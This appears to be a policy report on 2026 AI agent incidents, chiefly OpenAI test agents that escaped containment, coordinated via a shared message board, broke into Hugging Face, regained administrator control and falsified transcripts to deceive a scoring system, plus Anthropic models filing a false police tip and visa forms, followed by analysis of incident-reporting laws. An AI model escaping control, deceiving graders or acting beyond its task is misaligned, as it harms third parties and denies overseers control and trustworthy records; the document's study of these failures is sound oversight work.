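- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service and crashed it, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, closed the holes they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July.

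The leaders handling the July problem did not realise that agents had been communicating, although the June responders had seen it. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents were back on the internet.

The same weakness affected all three warnings, so their chances of failing were not independent. If they had been independent, and each had had an even chance of leading somebody to stop the tests for good, all three would have failed only one time in eight. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it needed clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a test.

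### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data was affected |
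| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its research computers |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which AI models sort through security alerts and link related ones. But several of the company's tools had raised alerts during the attack, and nobody put them together in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report. The attack peaked on a Saturday. By the time Hugging Face shut the agents out on Monday, they had carried out at least 94% of the roughly 17,600 actions that its investigators recovered.

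Luck may have helped. METR found that many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on Sunday. It could not find out why, but thinks an outside process probably shut them down.

The damage was limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests. The agents also copied four private code repositories and collected many passwords and keys. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and software it distributes.

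In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August timeline shows that the team discovered later activity on OpenAI's own computers, six days after Hugging Face ended the break-in. Searching for a connection, OpenAI soon found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had been in contact since 17 July.

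Hugging Face fixed the vulnerabilities the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes any day of the week.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that they could run themselves. METR's team also had trouble with such filters until OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them. In both cases, a measure meant to prevent misuse hindered the response to an attack. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have a suitable model ready before they need it.

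### The agents on OpenAI's own computers

The alert on 19 July came from a separate event. Agents from a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared service, and used them to regain administrator control. OpenAI had not detected the earlier intrusion, so it had not removed the keys and code, and this failure of response made the next loss of control easier.

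The agents then gained administrator control of a research computing cluster. Most of the serious steps in OpenAI's timeline came after the 12:03 alert. At 14:43 agents were reading stored secrets, 956 in all. They took over an underlying machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34 an agent captured a flag, and three minutes later responders began stopping the tests.

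Detection had therefore worked, at least for this event, but the agents continued for another five and a half hours. Staff could have prevented all of these steps by halting the tests within an hour of the alert. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning. They estimate that this material covers a little over 90% of what the agents on the board did between 7 and 13 July.

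About 1,200 agents had used the board. They could work out their flags within hours, but they had read the benchmark's published paper and inferred that the scoring system would also check how they got the flags. They then worked together on ways to deceive it. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about the scoring, whereas OpenAI had first described it as an attempt to steal solutions. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the motive. The attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check.

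The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

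Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to these terms. One argued that a report is not independent if its subject can edit it and can refuse access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back to see more data. METR acknowledges that it considered the effect on companies' willingness to allow future investigations, but stands by its findings.

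The agreed questions were a more serious limit. They covered what the agents did and why, but not whether the safeguards worked, how OpenAI handled the incident or what happened on 19 July. Outsiders examined the models' behaviour, while the public account of OpenAI's detection and response comes mostly from OpenAI. The reviews of Credit Suisse's failure had a similar gap between supervision and resolution.

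### Layers that failed together

The shared service was meant to keep agents apart from the internet and from each other, and both barriers failed. An invented example shows why the two failures together were so damaging. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, so that on average two will find one. If the agents cannot communicate, OpenAI has to deal with two escaped agents, but if they share a message board, every agent that reads it can follow the first two.

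Leaving safeguards off for the test removed protection both before and after the escape. The instructions and the reviewing model would mostly have helped with prevention. In later experiments, OpenAI's product instructions and the software around the model made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym tasks. The reasoning monitors could have revealed an agent's plan to get out before the escape and shown staff where the agents had gone afterwards. At Anthropic, one setting had similarly turned off both blocking and logging on contractors' platforms.

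Agents also interfered with the evidence that a response would need. METR found that about 7% of the agents in its sample had made their transcripts show false results for some actions. The cases it found were small, obvious trials aimed at the scoring system. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received. But the agents showed little sign of trying to falsify their written reasoning, which supports monitoring it. The secrets that agents obtained on 19 July included credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the network alerts were not fully independent of the systems they covered either.

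### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and later removed the shared service from its sandboxes. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work using models from the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes longer-term changes. Reasoning monitors must now cover every test and reinforcement-learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused some training in August and kept its largest planned run on hold.

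A research model nevertheless gained limited internet access in September, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company has also introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

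OpenAI's strongest evidence that any of this would have worked in July is its calculation that its August monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But that alert could have come as late as early on 10 July, when the agents had already been on the internet for two days, so the calculation supports the monitors as response rather than prevention. OpenAI had also improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so their success on it is weaker evidence of how they would perform in the next one, in which agents may behave differently.

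Somebody also has to act on an alert, and on 27 June nobody did. The 30-minute rule addresses this by making a pause the default, but it will be hard to keep if false alarms are common. If 1% of 20,000 harmless agents set off a severe alert, staff would have to investigate 200 agents and might start dismissing alerts too easily. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes a post-mortem for security chiefs that recommends giving named people advance authority to shut agents down.

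The 35-second figure covers only the last step of a response:

time agents remain active = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

In July, the agents were detected about 276 hours after they returned to the internet, and it took another five and a half hours to decide to stop them and begin doing so. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding a problem. If the decision took another 30 minutes and the halt took 35 seconds, the whole response would take about an hour.

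But suppose the monitors miss one escape in ten, and each missed escape lasts 276 hours, as the one in July did. The average escape then lasts 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 276, or about 28 hours. Halving the number of misses would reduce that to about 15 hours, while an instant halt would save 35 seconds. The halt system might have prevented most of the damage on 19 July if somebody had promptly ordered a halt, but it could not have helped at Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to halt.

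A ban on live internet access would have changed less than it seems to, because the July sandboxes already had no direct access. Its effect depends on whether agents can still get around it through other systems. Removing the shared service closed the route the agents used, but the September incident shows that closing one route was not enough. That incident also provides some evidence of a better response, because OpenAI stopped work over limited internet access, which it had not done in late May.

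A safety case might have helped, depending on how OpenAI used it. The company says it had tested and validated the sandbox before July, so a safety case might simply have cited those tests. But it would also have had to rely on the claim that agents could not reach the internet, and an internal team knew by late May that they could. A rule to stop testing when evidence contradicts a claim in the safety case could have prevented the break-in.

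OpenAI could test the whole sequence by staging harmless escapes without warning the staff on duty and measuring how long each takes to detect and stop. Some of these drills should take place on a Saturday.

### A false tip that took two months to find

Anthropic's incidents caused far less harm, but at least one took much longer to come to light. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

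In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The harm an incident causes is a poor measure of how well a company responds to it. OpenAI's agents were easy to notice because they crashed one service and set off alarms at two companies. The single false tip disrupted no computers, and its recipients had no reason to suspect an AI developer. If it had led detectives to an innocent person, two months would have been a long time to wait for a correction. Detection times for small incidents are therefore worth recording. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such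 incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth.

### Faulty containment or a warning about the models

Some security specialists see the break-in as an ordinary failure of containment. A panel convened by SANS concluded that "Nothing in the attack was new, and that is the warning". noze points out that the agents took over several Hugging Face clusters through an account mistakenly given full administrator rights. OpenAI also made familiar mistakes, such as giving many sandboxes the same password and dismissing an alert. Schneier compared the incident with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. The Philadelphia tip also fits this view, because Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and needed little skill to fill in a web form.

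OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". On this view, it matters most that the agents found previously unknown flaws, divided up the work and continued for days. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR found that over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack joined in, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. A few refused, including one that wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part.

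The speed of the second escape is the best evidence that the models matter. OpenAI's security team made a normal repair after finding a compromised service: it rebuilt the service and closed the known holes. Agents got around the repair in less than two days. The same repair might have stopped human intruders for months. OpenAI can correct a shared password or an unclear rule about alerts, but it also has to assume that thousands of agents will look for the next mistake and tell each other when they find it.

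If containment was the main problem, OpenAI's new sandboxes and monitors should make a repeat unlikely even with the same models. If the models' behaviour was the main problem, better containment only delays a repeat, and OpenAI also has to train models to stop when a task is impossible. The September incident is weak evidence that behaviour was the main problem, because the access was limited and OpenAI was still upgrading its systems. The 100-fold improvement from product instructions suggests that behaviour can be changed with little effort. But even 1% of 700 attackers is seven agents, and at Hugging Face one agent found the passwords that the others used.

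## AI laws: duties before an incident and duties after it

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI decided for itself which tests to stop, which outsiders to invite and which safeguards to change. AI laws in the United States and Europe require developers to plan for serious failures and to report some of them, but rarely require anyone to check that a developer has repaired the safeguards that failed.

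### Four sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

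New York's RAISE Act copies SB 53's main definitions. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, provides the details.

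The US federal government relies mainly on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two further steps in October. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. About a week later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test AI agents.

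| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code | US federal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force | Mostly voluntary |
| Duty before an incident | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; publish a report on each new model | As in California | Test models, reduce systemic risks and keep models secure | Offer the government early access to top models |
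| Duty after an incident | Report it | Report it | Report it, with possible corrective measures | Disclose it and remedy harm; find the cause and strengthen controls |
| Trigger | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | Death, or serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | An agent's significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls |
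| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Immediately, according to the task force |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority under the 24-hour rule | An office in the Department of Financial Services; same 24-hour rule | The European Commission's AI Office | Federal officials, including NIST, the NSA and CISA |
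| Power to order a change | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation | None; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | The Commission can press for stronger safeguards or a model's withdrawal, backed by fines | None under the practices |

The federal government has also stopped models through export controls, which have no formal connection with incident reports. Lawfare reported in October that the June order disclaims any licensing requirement, yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used these controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.

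California added two AI laws in September 2026, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit. AB 1405 requires people who audit AI companies' compliance with state law to register from 2029, and bars them from evaluating their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors and takes effect in January, according to Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. If someone later sues over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Some developers may therefore pay for an audit beforehand because they could be sued after an incident. They will have to wait, because the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for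 these auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

### Why the break-in fell below California's threshold

California officials said that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026. SB 53's definition makes it easy to see how they could reach that view. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

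- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. SB 53 sets the level at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out does not count.

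OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the deception clause is open to argument, because some agents falsified their transcripts to deceive the test's scoring system. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for deception tests might not apply. But the known falsifications were minor, and the clause requires the deception itself, not the break-in, to show the increased risk.

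*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the law's failure to cover the hacks a mistake. The gap partly reflects an expectation that AI incidents would happen after deployment. Legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that incident reporting would help the state monitor models after deployment. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) likewise recommended a mandatory regime for incidents after deployment, which would have missed an attack that began inside a test.

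The result would be the same under New York's law if the break-in happened again in 2027. But the office that runs the law can consider further reporting requirements, so New York may be able to collect more information without a new statute.

A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped, because the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the problem, and most of the delay came before that. OpenAI announced its role a day after linking its agents to the break-in, well within California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours. Most of the delay also came before discovery in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September, and the police heard in early October.

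A lower reporting threshold could have mattered much more. An OpenAI team saw cases of forbidden internet access in late May. If those cases had counted as reportable near misses with a 15-day deadline, a report would have been due by mid-June, nearly four weeks before agents took the first secrets from Hugging Face.

Thresholds limited to disasters also give regulators very little to measure. Suppose that one escape in 1,000 leads to a death or to $1 billion of damage. After 80 escapes, the regulator would have a 92% chance of having received no reports, regardless of how quickly companies had stopped the escapes. But if companies had to report all 80, and had taken more than an hour to notice 20 of them, the regulator could estimate that monitoring misses about a quarter of escapes in the first hour, give or take 10 percentage points. Anyone judging prevention and response together would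 need a conditional failure probability like this one.

### The same incident under European and federal rules

GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in, though it is debatable whether the AI Act required this. The Act excludes research and testing of a model before it goes on the market. This seems to exempt the research model that most of the agents ran on, but not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

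The notice did not require anyone outside OpenAI to investigate, and METR's team had access only because OpenAI granted it. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after the break-in.

The federal practices fit the incident much better. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The practices also cover near misses, which create a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The break-in clearly qualifies, and the escapes in May probably would have too.

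A smaller case from Hoefer shows how far this definition differs from California's. Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. SB 53 would not require a report because the filings caused no injury or serious damage, but the case looks much like a federal control incident.

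### Whether a report leads to a repair

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review each incident report from a developer, but it cannot order the developer to change anything. Large developers review their frameworks at least once a year and decide which other events will trigger an update. The attorney general can seek a fine if a developer breaks its own framework, so a developer that leaves incidents off its list of triggers avoids the risk of being fined for not updating after one.

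The same office receives the summaries of risks from internal use. Its staff could compare a developer's spring account of its test environments with what agents did there in the summer. But SB 53 does not require this comparison, and the agency that approved BP's Macondo well never made the equivalent one.

The EU code goes further and calls for a company's incident report to analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or that the model got around. It also lists serious incidents and near misses as reasons for a company to reassess its whole safety framework. This is the clearest link from response back to prevention in any of the binding regimes, although companies can comply with the Act without signing the code. The company does the analysis itself, and GovAI objects that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with the rest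 of the industry.

As written, the federal practices link prevention and response most strongly. They advise developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs, find the root cause and strengthen controls before the system resumes operation, so a developer that only reports a failure isn't following them.

But the advice is voluntary, and it depends on someone testing the repair. OpenAI closed the holes it knew about before it resumed testing in July, but its agents soon got out again. A stricter version would have developers use agents to attack the repaired system before putting it back into use.

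### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in, which he called "entirely foreseeable", as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists the claims as public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both are general laws that do not depend on SB 53's threshold.

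IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. The figure includes lesser events as well as successful attacks. The complaint also describes a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, in which an agent left its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours before reviewers stepped in. If that is right, detection had improved greatly since July, but OpenAI was still slow to stop the run.

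OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the lawsuit seems to single out the company. It also said it had made extensive and transparent efforts to address the problem. No court has yet tested the allegations.

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, but the court could count them differently. The injunction the state seeks matters more, because it could force OpenAI to change how it tests models. A judge would then be ordering changes to prevention because of what an incident revealed, which the Office of Emergency Services has no power to do. This could take years, though, and the judge would see only the cases the attorney general chose to bring.

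### Proposed repairs in California

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and better security to stop models from getting around internal controls. The proposal would strengthen both prevention and detection, but the parts Engadget quotes do not make one depend on the other.

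GovAI's seven recommendations concentrate on what happens after a failure:

| Recommendation | What it might have changed in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI would have had to report the escapes in May | Strengthens response |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The research model would have counted although OpenAI never released it | Strengthens response |
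| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Outsiders could have examined OpenAI's safeguards as well as its agents | Can join the two |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Hugging Face might have learned before 20 July whose agents had attacked it | Strengthens response |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators could have relied on a more complete record | Strengthens response |
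| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | OpenAI would have had less to fear from reporting in May | Strengthens response |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | An authority could have followed up the holes found in May | Joins the two |

The last recommendation matters most here, because without it a regulator could collect excellent reports about safeguards that nobody repaired. Sharing lessons also needs its own rules. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other developers to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but found the details of its use unclear. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the agreement, stressed getting timely information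 to the right people.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's basic approach. They argue that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to fix detailed rules early, but that waiting leaves society exposed. They would let companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and give government the means to check it. They want California to become better at evaluation and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This would strengthen oversight both before and after an incident, and officials could connect the two by using incident reports to check a company's claims about its safeguards. The approach still needs someone with the power to act when a company fails the check.

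Governor Gavin Newsom asked state advisers for AI safety recommendations in September, and some of the ideas came from SB 1047, a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the resulting plan, published in November, would create binding state standards, independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and authority to order an emergency shutdown. The plan would also cut the reporting deadline to 48 hours and widen the range of reportable incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. To keep auditors independent, the plan suggests that the state might assign them to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors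 feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

One part of the plan directly links prevention and response. After each shutdown order, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify the lessons and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. But officials could issue an order only on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and CalMatters describes the power as meant for cases in which companies refuse to act. OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July, before any official knew that its agents were involved, so officials would not have issued an order and this rule would not have required an investigation. The legislature could change the rule to require an investigation after serious incidents too.

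### Proposals in London and Washington

The United Kingdom has no legislation on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute is not a regulator and tests models by agreement with companies. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps. Several concern prevention, such as independent verification of safety claims, controls on training and evidence of safety before release. Others concern response, including mandatory incident reporting and compensation for victims. The list also includes a power to halt deployment, which could serve either purpose depending on when officials used it.

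A list of ten gaps could easily lead to ten separate rules. The committee partly anticipated this by asking the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would work together. That request does more to connect prevention and response than any item on the list. According to Tech.eu, the government had already begun separate work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

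*The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 Transformer article, compares three proposals in Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about the July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, lists transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and emergency authority among the bill's main parts. These parts cover duties before and after an incident, although the bill would not set binding federal safety standards. Having both kinds of duty in one bill doesn't ensure that anyone uses incident reports to revise an audit.

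Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would mainly strengthen prevention. Regulators could judge prevention and response together if approval also depended on a tested plan for stopping the model and repairing its safeguards, as an American reactor licence depends on an evacuation plan. But approval before release would come too late for incidents that begin in testing, like the one in July.

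The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An evaluator might have heard about the escapes in May and asked why testing continued, so this draft has the best chance of connecting prevention and post-failure response in daily practice. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

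### Whether the rules favour large companies

Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 53 risked "entrenching the biggest players" because start-ups could not afford to comply with different rules in 50 states (Fortune, 2025). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, similarly complained that the September bills would create a separate Californian auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

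Fixed costs take a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. SB 53 addresses this by applying the framework duty only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies that train frontier models must still report critical incidents, but the fines apply only to large developers. A start-up that doesn't train frontier models has no duties under the law.

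The complaint about conflicting state rules is stronger, though New York's use of California's definitions has weakened it for now. A company operating in both states can investigate an incident once and meet the shorter deadline. Both states also let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. Conflicts will become more likely if each state widens its threshold differently, which is a good reason to adopt the federal definition of a control incident instead of writing several new ones.

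Exempting small developers also creates a safety risk, because an attacker can use a small company's model as easily as a large one's. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks later. A short incident report costs less than an audit, so near-miss reporting could reasonably apply to companies too small for the other duties.

### Whether reporting discourages candour

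A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that plaintiffs and prosecutors would want the same information. Engineers who expect a court to read their report may write less, or avoid looking for problems they would then have to describe.

California's lawsuit gives both sides some evidence. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents, and other developers will have noticed that the number now appears in the complaint against it. But OpenAI had left at least 53 of those incidents out of its public reports, so voluntary disclosure was incomplete.

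Existing laws offer some protection. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so competitors and journalists can't get them through records requests. But California's attorney general can receive the reports and pass them to other authorities. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours that would shield companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

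If a safe harbour let a company escape liability for an attack by reporting it, the company would have less reason to prevent the next one. A narrower safe harbour could protect reporting by stopping courts from using the report itself as evidence. The company would still be liable for the harm, but plaintiffs would have to prove it from other sources.

Another option is to separate reporting for learning from reporting for enforcement. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and draws on reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. It compares systems run by regulators with those run by other agencies, and considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. A developer might have to report serious incidents to a regulator but send near misses to a body with no power to punish it. But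 the regulator might not learn about a weak safeguard in time to demand a repair, so the second body would need a way to warn the regulator without handing over the whole report.

### Whether liability could replace prior rules

In theory, making developers pay for harm could coordinate prevention and response better than any of these laws. A developer that paid for all the harm it caused would bear the full sum in the first section's spending model, *p(x)L(y) + x + y*. It would then have an incentive to find the best mix of prevention and response, without a regulator having to work out the right amount of either.

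The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and it costs less to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or might escape being sued. Shavell concluded that society should often use both.

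AI developers probably know more than regulators about how their models fail, but the two problems that favour regulation are also serious. A pandemic or an attack on a power grid could cost more than any developer owns, and victims might struggle to prove which model helped the attacker.

Suppose, for illustration, that an accident would cause 100 units of harm and, as in the earlier model, spending *x* on prevention cuts its probability to 1/(1+x). Spending 9 minimizes the total cost of prevention and expected harm at 19, with a 10% chance of an accident. But suppose the developer has assets of only 20 and would lose a lawsuit half the time. It expects to pay 10 after an accident, so it spends only about 2.2 on prevention. The chance of an accident rises to 32% and the total cost to about 34. A rule requiring the developer to spend 6 would reduce the total cost to about 20, even though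 6 is less than the best amount.

In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Stein and Harris (2025) argue that the public needs a way to hold AI companies accountable for injuries, but acknowledge that courts could take from a few years to a decade or more to settle the question. SB 1047 would have imposed liability only for mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The break-in would not have met such a threshold, just as it did not meet SB 53's.

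Near misses are a particular problem for liability. Hugging Face could claim the cost of its investigation and repairs, but that sum reflects the damage the agents did, not the damage they could have done. Penalties can be based on the danger the agents posed, which is one advantage of a public lawsuit like California's over a private claim.

Limited assets weaken the incentive to prepare a response even more than the incentive to prevent an accident. In the example, a shutdown system that cut the harm from 100 to 50 would save society 50 units per accident but save the developer nothing, because a successful lawsuit would take everything it owned either way. Raising the damages would not change this, but requiring developers to build and test such a system would.
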